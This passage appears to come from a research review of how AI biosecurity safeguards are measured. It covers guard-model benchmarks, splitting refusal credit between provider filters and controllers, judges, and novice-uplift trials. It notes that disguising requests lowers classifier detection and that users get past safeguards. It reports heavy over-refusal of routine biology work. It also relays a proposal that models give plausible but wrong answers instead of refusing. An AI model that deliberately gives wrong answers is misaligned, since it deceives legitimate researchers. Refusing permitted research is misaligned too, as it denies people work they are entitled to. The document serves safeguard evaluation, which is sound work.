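BELLS dates from early 2025, and the products have improved since. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best guard model caught 94.9% of plainly harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. The best general model caught 93.5%, not a statistically significant difference, and took almost four times as long. The guard model cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts when run one at a time and less than half a cent in batches.

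That guard model also caught all 100 requests about weapons of mass destruction. However, the dataset excludes borderline content by design, and such content causes most of the difficulty in biology. Products that specialise in detecting jailbreaks relied heavily on the style of a request. On harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for these products and 14.2% for general models.

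Waibl and colleagues also found a problem with synthetic test data. A small Mistral model scored suspiciously well on requests that another Mistral model had written. When the researchers had a different model reword those requests, the small model's detection rate fell from 97% to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. Anthropic's automated tests may have a similar bias, since Claude models helped write the examples and served as the classifiers. The human red teaming is less likely to have this bias.

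Hidden hazards are much harder for guard models to detect. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six open guard models on 73 tasks from BioSecBench-Refusal, the agent benchmark LatchBio helped create. The best model, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the 33 red-team tasks but also refused 55% of the 40 routine ones. Its selectivity was therefore 21 points, and with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 42.

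The guard models often seemed to refuse routine work because it named a disease. Five of the six refused a study of a virus that causes meningitis and a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons label to legitimate tasks 34 times and to red-team tasks only three times, which means many of its correct refusals had the wrong label.

Four of these guard models also appear in BELLS-O, which makes it possible to compare their false-positive rates on everyday requests and on biology.

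| Guard model | Everyday requests refused (BELLS-O) | Routine biology tasks refused (LatchBio) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.0% | 55% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% to 0.7%, depending on size | 35% |
| WildGuard | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The comparison is rough because the versions and settings may differ, and LatchBio pasted raw data files such as DNA sequences into the prompts. But the gap is far too large to come from small differences in settings. It confirms that a guard model's false-positive rate on everyday questions does not predict its rate on biology questions.

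LatchBio's title claims more than the test can support. The tasks are fictional, nobody measured whether an assistant helped to make a weapon, and the company cautions that it examined only one layer of safeguards. Most developers had not trained their guard models to find hazards hidden in biological data, and the models had no tools for analysing it. This small test by a company is good evidence that these products shouldn't be the main safeguard for a biology assistant, but it provides little evidence about the private filters at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

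### What filters do better than other layers, and where they fail

A filter's greatest practical advantage is that the developer can change it without retraining the main model. If attackers find a weakness, Anthropic can revise the constitution, generate new examples and train a new classifier. A filter also lets a developer treat one subject differently from the rest. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, which let it release the model to users in other fields while it worked on a more precise classifier. Probes are less flexible because each model needs its own.

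Filters are also easy to test separately, at least in principle. A classifier takes text and returns a label or a score, so an evaluator can run it on thousands of labelled questions without involving the main model. The evaluator can then vary the threshold and see how many more legitimate questions the filter would block for each additional dangerous one it caught. A model's trained refusals have no equivalent threshold to adjust.

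Usually, only the developer can do this for the most important filters. Waibl and colleagues had to leave Constitutional Classifiers out of their comparison because outsiders can't run them separately. Filters can also obstruct tests of the main model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its classifiers refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

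Computing cost used to be a strong argument against filters, but it is now a weak one for developers that can use probes. A company that builds on someone else's hosted model can't read the model's activations, so it still has to pay for a separate classifier. The prices in BELLS-O suggest that this is affordable for most products.

Reliance on surface cues is a more serious limitation. A filter that reacts to the name of a pathogen will block questions from the people who study it and may miss a hazard that nobody has named. Larger classifiers and better examples of harmless research should both help, but the published evidence comes mostly from chemistry.

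Published weights also don't include the filters, and even a hosted service can lose their protection through an ordinary software fault like the one in Anthropic's prototype. An evaluator should therefore test the filter both by itself, on labelled biology questions, and in the deployed product, checking there that an answer stops when the filter flags it.

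## Working out which layer produced a refusal

If a tester credits a company's filter with the provider's blocks, the company can add a useless filter to a well-guarded model and get an excellent test result. It may discover the mistake only when it switches to another model and loses the protection.

One of Mahato's controllers, a lexical one, looks for certain words and formatting features in the request and the draft answer. With this controller behind Claude Opus 4.5, selectivity on RefusalBench was 55.3 percentage points. With it behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, selectivity was 2.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The controller contributed nothing to the higher score, because the provider had already blocked every dual-use prompt sent to Opus.

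### Splitting the credit between provider and controller

Mahato's method records three facts about each request, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- P is 1 if the provider blocks the request before the controller sees it.
- D is 1 if the controller warns, redacts or refuses. It is always 0 when the provider has already blocked the request.
- I is 1 if anything on the access path intervened.

The three are related by a simple formula:

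I = P + (1 − P)D

If the provider blocks a request, P is 1 and the second term disappears, so the controller gets no credit. The outcome depends entirely on the controller when the provider lets the request through, because P is then 0.

Selectivity splits in the same way:

S = S(P) + ΔS(D)

S(P) is the selectivity of the provider's blocks alone. ΔS(D), the controller's contribution, is the share of all dangerous requests that only the controller stopped, minus the share of all legitimate requests that only the controller stopped. It is negative if the second share is larger.

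Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | 100 dangerous requests | 100 legitimate requests | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider blocks | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Controller blocks | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 85 | 19 | 66 |

The controller in this example is fairly good, blocking half of the 30 dangerous requests that reach it and only a tenth of the 90 legitimate ones. It adds only 6 points because the provider leaves it little to do. ΔS(D) therefore measures how useful a controller is behind a particular provider, which may differ greatly from how well it judges requests.

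The order of the layers also affects how many refusals are attributed to each. Suppose two filters each block 80 of 100 dangerous questions, and 70 of those are the same questions. Together they block 90. Whichever filter runs first is credited with 80 and the other with 10, although they are equally good. Mahato therefore describes his method as accounting for observed actions. It does not estimate what would have happened without the provider's blocks.

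### The provider floor

Because a controller cannot reverse the provider's blocks, the share of legitimate questions that the whole assistant blocks, B, is at least as large as the share that the provider blocks, B(P):

B ≥ B(P)

If B(P), the provider floor, is above the limit a company has set for the burden on legitimate users, no controller setting can meet that limit. If the limit is 20% and the floor is 12%, the controller can block up to 8 more of every 100 legitimate questions, or about 9% of the 88 that reach it.

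In an exploratory study, Mahato found high floors for two Claude models. On 181 questions that a public dataset labels as legitimate, the provider blocked 33.1% of them for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. He tried six controllers at 22 threshold settings each, and none could meet his 20% limit with either model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini both had floors of zero.

The floor depends heavily on the questions. In his later studies of Opus 4.5, the provider blocked none of 107 routine laboratory questions, but 29.8% of the legitimate questions in another dataset and 44.7% of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. A company should measure the floor on questions from its own users. If the floor is too high, the company needs a different model or trusted access from the provider, because a better controller won't lower it.

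### Two tests with the rules fixed in advance

Mahato ran two studies in August 2026. He fixed their rules before collecting the data, which makes them more convincing than the exploratory study.

The RefusalBench study (Study 2) placed three controllers behind each of two models, for six combinations. A combination passed if it blocked no more than 20% of the routine questions in LAB-Bench, a benchmark of laboratory research tasks, and its selectivity on RefusalBench was above zero, with a margin for statistical error on each condition. Two combinations passed, both with Opus 4.5. One used the lexical controller, and the other used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a moderator, with instructions to read each request and draft answer and choose an action.

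Study 3 tested the two passing combinations on BioCalibrate, a public dataset of paired biology questions. Mahato used the 104 pairs in which one question should be answered and the other refused, according to the dataset's labels.

| Study and access path | Dangerous questions blocked | Legitimate questions blocked | Selectivity (points) | Controller's contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
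| RefusalBench, provider alone | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 | – |
| RefusalBench, with lexical controller | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 | 0.0 |
| RefusalBench, with Gemini moderator | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 51.1 | −4.3 |
| BioCalibrate, provider alone | 92 of 104 | 31 of 104 | 58.7 | – |
| BioCalibrate, with lexical controller | 95 of 104 | 31 of 104 | 61.5 | +2.9 |
| BioCalibrate, with Gemini moderator | 92 of 104 | 42 of 104 | 48.1 | −10.6 |

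By the usual measure, both RefusalBench combinations look like successful safeguards. The split shows that the provider's blocks produced all of the selectivity, so both results reflect the same safeguard. Mahato did this analysis after seeing the results, but it is simple arithmetic on recorded actions, which left little room to choose a convenient method.

The lexical controller's 0.0 was the highest contribution possible, because no dual-use prompt got past the provider. It reached that score by leaving alone all 26 benign prompts that got through. The result does not show how it would handle a dangerous request.

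The 20% limit applied only to LAB-Bench, which also made passing easier than it sounds. On its 107 test questions, the path with the lexical controller blocked none and the path with the Gemini moderator blocked four. On the benign RefusalBench prompts, the same two paths blocked 45% and 49%, respectively.

The BioCalibrate study applied the limit to the legitimate question in each pair, and both paths failed. The provider alone had blocked 29.8% of those questions, so no controller could have passed.

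Twelve of the dangerous BioCalibrate questions got past the provider. The lexical controller stopped three of them and none of the 73 legitimate questions that reached it, so it contributed 2.9 points out of a possible 11.5. This is the only evidence in either study that a controller improved on Opus's own protection, and it is weak. With three successes in twelve, the controller's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 57%. The questions also overlap, because the dataset's creator had a model generate variants of 30 hand-written examples.

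With Gemini 2.5 Flash, more dual-use prompts reached the controllers because the provider blocked none of the 47. The Gemini moderator contributed 6.4 points and the lexical controller 2.1, but both figures were within the margin of error.

### When a formatting fault looks like over-refusal

The Gemini moderator appears to have made Opus's selectivity worse in both studies, but the cause was malformed replies, not its judgements. The moderator had to return a score and an action in a fixed format, and sometimes failed to. Mahato counted each failure in the least favourable way, as a block if the question was legitimate and as no action if it was dangerous.

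In the RefusalBench study, all of the moderator's valid replies about Opus drafts were "allow", so the two extra benign blocks, and the −4.3 points, came from malformed replies. In the BioCalibrate study, the moderator produced 14 malformed replies. Eleven were on legitimate questions and caused the entire increase from 31 blocks to 42. The other three were on dangerous questions and earned no credit, so the total for dangerous questions stayed at 92.

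The operator of a live service has to decide whether to deliver or block an answer when the moderator's reply is malformed. Delivering it would make the moderator's contribution on BioCalibrate zero. Blocking it would bring the totals to 95 dangerous questions and 42 legitimate ones, and the contribution would be −7.7 points instead of −10.6. Neither choice makes the contribution positive, because none of the moderator's valid replies blocked anything. It gave valid replies for nine dangerous questions and allowed all nine.

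A moderator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much bigger formatting problem. In the exploratory study, it worked well behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, contributing 59.6 points and blocking only 3.3% of legitimate test questions. In the RefusalBench study, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, 253 of its 354 replies were malformed and the assistant's selectivity was −72.3 points. The main fault was in its output format, so the selectivity figure alone doesn't show that it judged biology badly.

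Evaluators should report malformed replies separately from decisions to block. A developer can often fix malformed replies with a software change, but fixing poor judgement about what to block requires better instructions or a better model.

### What the provider's share conceals

The accounting has only two parties, and one of them, the "provider", covers several layers. An API-level refusal of a request to Opus might come from a filter on the question, a filter on the answer or a probe. It might also come from safety training, if the service returns the same signal when the model itself declines. Mahato reached Opus through Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, so it is also unclear which company's system produced the block. The 55.3 points can therefore be attributed only to the whole access path up to the controller.

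The provider's share may leave out some effects of safety training. Mahato counted a provider refusal only when the API returned a refusal signal and no text. If a model wrote "I can't help with that" as an ordinary reply, the reply went to the controller as a draft. Since the draft contained nothing objectionable, the method might record no intervention. The zero floors for Gemini and o4-mini therefore don't mean that those models answered everything.

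An evaluator could fix this by adding a third term. If M is 1 when the model itself writes a refusal, the formula becomes:

I = P + (1 − P)M + (1 − P)(1 − M)D

This version separates written refusals from API-level ones, but it still credits each layer only with what earlier layers missed. It also assumes the provider's filter acts before the model, but an output filter acts afterwards and can replace a written refusal with an API-level one.

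When the first layer blocks every prompt, a test can't show how the later layers would have responded. The provider blocked all 47 dual-use prompts in the RefusalBench study, so the study doesn't show how many Opus itself would have refused. The model's own behavior matters if the provider later loosens its filter, or if the filter fails because of a software fault like the one in Anthropic's classifier prototype.

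The controllers were simple research tools. The lexical controller used fixed word lists and formatting rules, and the moderators were general language models with brief instructions. Mahato cautions that his results are not evidence about production systems such as Constitutional Classifiers. He also tried to repeat the BioCalibrate study on a model from another provider, but the model was unavailable and his rules did not allow a substitute. The two August studies therefore measured the provider effect on one Claude model over about a week.

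He suggests a stricter test that would require each future controller to make a clearly positive contribution behind models from two different providers. This would rule out most cases in which a controller gets credit for the model's own refusals.

Developers can go further by switching off each layer in turn and rerunning the same prompts, as Anthropic did with the attackers' prompts for its prototype. They could also run blocked requests through the later layers without showing the user the results. That would show which layers overlap and how much protection would remain if one failed.

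### Clues that outsiders can use

Outsiders can often tell whether a refusal came from the API or from the model's own text, even though they cannot switch off a provider's filters. The most direct clue is the stop reason, a code the API returns to explain why a reply ended. Marshall and colleagues used it to identify blocked requests in BioTIER. The code shows that a block occurred, but not which of the provider's filters caused it.

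Test software can easily miss the code. Mahato's first program read only the visible text, so it missed provider refusals. He noticed the problem after a few prompts, discarded the results and started again.

An empty reply without a refusal code is ambiguous. In one of Mahato's runs, a model sometimes used up its whole token allowance without producing a visible answer, and he counted these cases as missing data. When a reply is empty, Marshall and colleagues look for the model's reasoning, and record a refusal if the reasoning is empty too. Their rule could occasionally count a technical failure as a refusal, so evaluators should report how many refusals they inferred from empty replies alone.

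### A change in Gemini 3.1 Pro

Repeating a test can show when a provider has changed a layer. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, none of its refusals were API-level, but by 2 July almost all were. Over the same period, its correct refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two percentage points.

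Google most likely added a filter or started using an existing one. Marshall and colleagues attribute the improvement to safeguard changes after the model's release. The shifts in their repeat tests were spread broadly across the dangerous themes, so a patch for one narrow weakness probably doesn't explain them.

In May, the model refused 45.5% of the questions by itself. By July, its written refusals had almost disappeared, and the API filter was probably blocking many questions that the model would have refused anyway. The filter's real contribution was therefore closer to 28 points, although a tester who saw only the July results would attribute nearly all of the 73.5% to it.

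Even that estimate assumes that the model behind the filter stayed the same, which outsiders cannot check. The filter's apparently small effect on harmless questions is also uncertain, because most models answer nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts. A filter that blocked detailed research questions might barely change that score.

Still, we can learn more about the filter from this before-and-after comparison than we can about the one in front of Opus from Mahato's studies, because the comparison includes a measurement of what the model refused before API-level blocks took over.

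### Why one reason code proves little

In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues gave each refusal one of 16 reason codes, such as concern about misuse or lack of information. Of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 (99.8%) had the code "safety_policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' refusals came from a small set of standard messages instead of case-by-case reasoning.

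The study, not Anthropic, assigned the "safety_policy" code. Its judge models usually chose the code after reading the refusal, but the test software assigned it automatically to replies that carried a content-filter marker, which is why those replies all have the same code. "Safety_policy" was also the most common reason recorded for refusals by other developers' models, so it does not distinguish a filter from a trained refusal.

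The markers are better evidence. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, Anthropic's four models refused all 300 attempts, and every refusal came back as a content-filter marker. Mahato got a similar result when he tested three Claude models on the 47 dual-use prompts. The API reported a refusal for every prompt on all three models.

Repeating a prompt can also help show which layer refused it. Mahato sent each of 120 prompts to Opus 4.5 three times, and the provider made the same decision on all three attempts at each prompt. When Opus did write an answer, its wording often changed between attempts. A filter that reads the question would be expected to produce this pattern because the question stays the same, but a model with very consistent safety training could produce it too.

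Claude's refusals of benign prompts vary widely between kinds of task, which may also indicate how the filter works. Weidener and colleagues argue that a filter based only on the names of organisms or proteins would not produce this variation. They acknowledge that they did not test rewordings or remove individual keywords, so the filter could still be reacting to the vocabulary of certain tasks.

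These clues, and the small effect that instructions had on the Claude models in the system-prompt experiment, make a strong case that the API produced most of Claude's refusals in RefusalBench. They do not show how many of the same requests Claude would have refused because of its safety training alone.

### Comparing safeguards on the same prompts

To find out what a new layer would add, a company can test the same questions with and without it. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested six safeguards this way in August 2026. They placed each one on three models and sent 631 requests for toxin designs and 300 requests about harmless proteins.

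Two of the safeguards were safety prompts, one a generic instruction and the other Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to respond responsibly. Two were general guard models, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. The last two were small classifiers that the researchers trained on the same 600 examples. One started from BERT, a general language model, and the other, BioSafe-Guard, started from a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers.

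Each cell below shows the share of toxin requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

| Safeguard | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% / 1.8% | 2.7% / 0.4% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Generic safety prompt | 12.5% / 0.0% | 94.3% / 18.2% | 56.1% / 7.7% |
| Self-Reminder prompt | 9.8% / 0.0% | 92.1% / 15.3% | 3.6% / 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 28.2% / 9.3% | 25.2% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 9.3% |
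| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% / 11.3% | 84.2% / 11.3% | 84.2% / 11.3% |
| BERT classifier | 97.5% / 0.7% | 97.5% / 0.7% | 97.5% / 0.7% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% / 1.0% | 98.9% / 1.0% | 98.9% / 1.0% |

The safety prompts affected some models far more than others. The generic one raised refusals of toxin requests by 6 points on Model 1 and 92 points on Model 2. In the RefusalBench experiment, the effect of a restrictive instruction also varied greatly between models. The filters were much more consistent because they screen the request before it reaches the model.

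The filters' figures for toxin requests include refusals by the model behind the filter, while their figures for harmless requests count only the filter's own blocks. The models alone refused at most 1.8% of the harmless requests, so this inconsistency makes the filters look only slightly better than they are and does not affect their ranking.

### A hidden cost that the harmless requests missed

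BioSafe-Guard's advantage over the BERT classifier is small in these figures but large in a test of general biology knowledge that Quan and colleagues also gave the protected models. Model 1's score on that test fell from 94.0% to 55.5% with the BERT classifier in place, but only to 93.2% with BioSafe-Guard.

The classifier either blocks a question or passes it on unchanged, so it must have blocked at least 38% of the test questions to cause that drop. Yet it had blocked only 0.7% of the 300 harmless requests, which, unlike the biology test, were similar to the harmless examples in its training data. A classifier can therefore have a low false-positive rate on familiar material and still have a very high over-refusal rate elsewhere.

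Safety prompts can also make a model less accurate without making it refuse harmless requests. With the Self-Reminder prompt, Model 3 refused none of the harmless requests, but its score on the biology test fell from 46.7% to 36.6%. Evaluators should therefore measure correct answers on ordinary biology as well as refusals.

### How much to trust the winning guard

Quan and colleagues built both the best-performing guard and the benchmark used to test it. They kept the 631 test prompts out of the guard's training data, an important precaution, but the training and test prompts came from the same protein database, and most of the benchmark uses a single English template. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had no comparable preparation for such requests.

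The test is also easier than real use because its harmless requests concern non-toxic proteins, so a classifier could score well by blocking anything to do with toxins. The test does not show how the classifier would handle a legitimate question about a toxin, such as one from a scientist developing an antivenom. BioSafe-Guard's 1.0% false-positive rate is therefore most relevant to services whose users have no reason to study toxins.

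BioSafe-Guard was also less effective when the researchers disguised the purpose of the requests. Its detection rate fell from 98.9% to 92.0%, so the share it missed rose from about 1% to 8%.

One of the paper's headline claims also overstates the guard's effect. Quan and colleagues used software to estimate how often a model's output was both a plausible protein and probably toxic. They report that BioSafe-Guard reduced this rate to 0.5% or less for all 32 models in their wider audit. But seven of those models were already at or below 0.5% without it, including two that refused every request, so the guard could not improve their results on this test.

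The comparison is good evidence that a small, specialised classifier can do much better than a general guard model on the kind of request it was built for. Before relying on BioSafe-Guard, a company should test it behind the model the company uses and include questions about legitimate toxin research. It should count only the requests BioSafe-Guard blocks that the model and its provider don't already block.

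## Checking what gets through and whether it helps anyone do harm

Blocking a question reduces risk only if the withheld answer would have been correct, the user could have used it, and the same help was not available elsewhere. Knowing which layer blocked the question is therefore not enough to tell whether the block made anyone safer.

Suppose a model without safeguards answers 100 dangerous questions, and 60 of the answers are correct and complete. Suppose also that 30 of those 60 would help a particular user, but 25 of the 30 are available from another public model. Only five answers then give this user something new. A safeguard that blocks 80 of the 100 questions might stop all five or none of them, so its 80% refusal rate is a poor measure of how much it reduces risk.

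### Answers that hedge and still help

Some answers that get past a safeguard are incomplete. In RefusalBench, the judges labeled a reply "partial compliance" if it addressed the task but openly hedged and left out substantial parts of the answer. Across all three risk tiers, 15.8% of replies got this label.

Weidener and colleagues compared 18 frontier models and found that nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave hedged, partly helpful replies to at least 10% of them. Seven of the other models mostly refused, and two mostly answered in full. The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, and a cut-off of 15% would reduce the nine models to seven. Even so, hedged, partly helpful replies made up about a quarter of the nine models' replies to dual-use prompts.

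Refusal rates cannot distinguish full answers from partly helpful ones. Two of the nine models refused similar shares of the dual-use prompts, 17.0% and 14.0%. The first answered only 16.2% of the prompts in full and partly helped with 64.3%, while the second answered 64.7% in full and partly helped with 19.1%.

Only 32.4% of the nine models' 540 partly helpful replies had a reason code related to safety or misuse, so a hedge does not necessarily mean that the model detected a danger. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as missing information. Even when the reason was safety, the label does not show what the model left out. A safe completion that omits only the dangerous part of an answer gets the same label as a careless reply that omits something harmless.

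An evaluator therefore has to find out what each partly helpful reply contains. Biologists can read a sample, but a large test produces thousands of replies, so researchers would like to use language models as judges.

### Why automated judges could not confirm that content was gone

Mahato wanted to know whether his controllers' warnings and redactions had removed any operational information from the answers. He first tested whether automated judges could detect such a removal. He decided in advance to make no claim about content unless judges from two different model families passed this test.

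The test (Study 5) used answers changed in known ways, either by adding or deleting a passage or by changing only the format. A good judge should raise its score when operational detail increases, lower it when detail decreases, and keep it the same when only the format changes. Models from three families made 7,200 judgements, scoring several criteria at once.

No judge came close to passing. Directional accuracy, the share of cases in which a judge got the direction of the change right, ranged from 36.1% to 59.4%, below the required 90%. Accuracy on each judge's worst criterion ranged from 0% to 21.8%, below the required 80%.

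If the best of these judges did equally well on a real filter's edits, it would notice the loss in only about 59 of every 100 answers that had lost operational detail. Whether the score fell or stayed the same after filtering, it would be weak evidence about whether the dangerous part had gone. Mahato therefore does not claim that his controllers removed dangerous content or reduced biological risk. The same caution applies when a company reports how many answers its filter redacted.

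In a follow-up (Study 6), he looked for the cause. He made 240 edits to 120 new answers and had the three model families judge them in six formats, which produced 8,640 judgements. Asking about one criterion at a time raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. Asking for a category on an ordered scale instead of a number on a continuous one raised it by 10.8 points.

The ordered scale and single-criterion scoring worked best together. In the pooled results, the ordered scale added 16.0 points when the judge scored one criterion at a time but only 4.3 when it scored them all at once. Another format, in which the judge had to locate the changed passage before classifying it, lowered accuracy by 22.4 points. The main problem was again malformed output, because two of the three model families often failed to follow the strict format.

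An evaluator who needs automated judges should therefore have them score one criterion at a time on an ordered scale, and should first test them on edits with known answers. Passing such a test would still not be enough, because a judge might detect a missing step without correctly assessing whether it mattered. Mahato generated the edits from templates, and no human expert rated whether they changed what a reader could do.

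These results cast less doubt on refusal counts, because it is much easier to judge whether a model refused than how much useful detail remains. Weidener and colleagues compared their panel of judges with a simple program that searched for refusal phrases on a sample of 150 prompts, and the two agreed in 97.3% of cases.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a correct and complete answer may not help the person who receives it. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the model than without it, and the most direct way to measure it is to give people the task.

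*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

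Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Nine successes are too few to rule out uplift. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were harder than expected. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

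Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the tasks, which means it deserves less weight than the planned one. A small benefit most likely explains the data, but no benefit is still plausible.

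The participants' records also show why good benchmark scores may not carry over to the laboratory. In one task, the models often gave incorrect specifications, and a novice may not know enough to recognise such errors. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching them done.

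The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test safeguards. It does give a rough idea of how much help classifiers could have withheld from these users. If the unfiltered models helped them little, even a perfect filter could not have reduced that help by much.

Neither conclusion applies directly to someone planning harm today. The trial was easier than a real project because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

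### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

A second study found much more uplift on tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants without a science or engineering background switched between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task, either with or without AI.

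AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large effect of about 3.4-fold. The abstract's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Main measure | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy across eight problem sets |
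| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Internet and AI | 5.2% | About 17% |
| Safety classifiers | Off | Not varied |

The two studies used several of the same models, so differences in model quality probably don't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that a written problem only requires an answer, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The gap is also uncertain, because the laboratory trial could have missed a substantial effect.

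Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. The comparison may favour the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices therefore didn't get all the help the models could give, and people with more practice might gain more.

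Participants did no better with AI on one problem set, scoring 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suggest this removed the advantage of having AI find it. If so, much of the uplift may come from locating the right source. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants and some models refused to help.

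### What participants said about safeguards

According to the abstract of the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. In the results section, 89.6% is instead the share who gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards".

The second version is much weaker. The 89.6% figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the safeguards blocked. The analysis looked for signs of difficulty in what participants had written, mainly using language models and text searches, so the figure would include participants who met a refusal but didn't mention it and those who never asked anything a safeguard was meant to stop.

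The evidence from Zhang and colleagues supports the conclusion that the safeguards of mid-2025 did not noticeably hinder most of these participants on these tasks. The large gain in accuracy also supports this conclusion, since safeguards that blocked most of the useful help would have left little gain. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of AI in biology. But the participants worked on test problems related to biosecurity, some from public science benchmarks, and a provider might reasonably allow its model to help with many of them.

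They also argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A serious drawback is that a legitimate researcher who triggered the safeguard by mistake would receive the same wrong answer, with no warning that it was wrong.

Neither study had all three groups needed to measure a safeguard's effect on people: one using only the internet, one using the model with its safeguards, and one using the model without them. The difference in results between the last two groups is the uplift that the safeguards prevent.

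If such a trial counted only completed projects, it would need about 430 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 10% to 5%. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues also did, gives researchers more information from fewer participants. The trial should also include legitimate tasks, to show how much useful help the same safeguards prevent.

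### When another model will answer

A safeguard can work perfectly and still prevent little harm if the user can get the same help from another model. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on BioTIER's restricted questions. For 97.5% of the questions, at least one model gave an answer in at least four of ten attempts. For 99.0%, at least one model gave an answer at least once in ten attempts.

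Adding the other 51 models' answers to those of the least strict model raised the share of questions answered by only 2.3 percentage points. Stricter models refused nearly everything that more permissive ones refused, plus other questions.

Four of the leading commercial models, from four developers, together answered around 60% of the questions in July 2026. A user who wanted help from the most capable models would therefore have met more refusals than one would expect from the 97.5% figure.

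Marshall and colleagues argue that one model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if a comparably capable model refuses only 6% of the same questions. The comparison depends on capability because a weaker model may give a confident but wrong answer to a difficult question. The 97.5% is therefore only an upper limit on how much of the help is available elsewhere.

The value of a safeguard depends on how much better the protected model is than the best alternative. If U(m) is a user's chance of success with the protected model when its safeguards are off, and U(a) is the chance with the best alternative, the most that a perfect safeguard can take away is:

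U(m) − U(a)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user has a 5% chance of success with the internet alone, 12% with a freely available model and 17% with a stronger model. A perfect safeguard on the stronger model lowers the user's chance from 17% to 12%, a reduction of 5 percentage points, because the user can still turn to the freely available one. An evaluator who compared the stronger model only with the internet would expect a reduction of 12 points.

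A perfect safeguard on the weaker model alone would achieve nothing, because the user would choose the stronger one. But if the stronger model already has a perfect safeguard, adding one to the weaker model lowers the chance by another 7 points. The value of one provider's safeguard can therefore depend on what other providers do, which is a good argument for a common minimum standard. Marshall and colleagues recommend such a standard, but they also warn that identical safeguards could all miss the same things.

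The calculation assumes that every user knows about the alternative and is willing to switch. Someone acting on impulse might give up after a refusal, so the safeguard would prevent more harm than calculated. A person with a serious plan has more reason to keep looking.

Anthropic justifies strict safeguards on Fable 5 by pointing to the model's greater capability. In August 2026, it reported that its own assessments showed the model could give a malicious user capabilities they "could not find anywhere else". It also reported that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. By this reasoning, it makes sense to pass blocked questions to the weaker Opus 5, because the user loses only the additional help Fable 5 could give.

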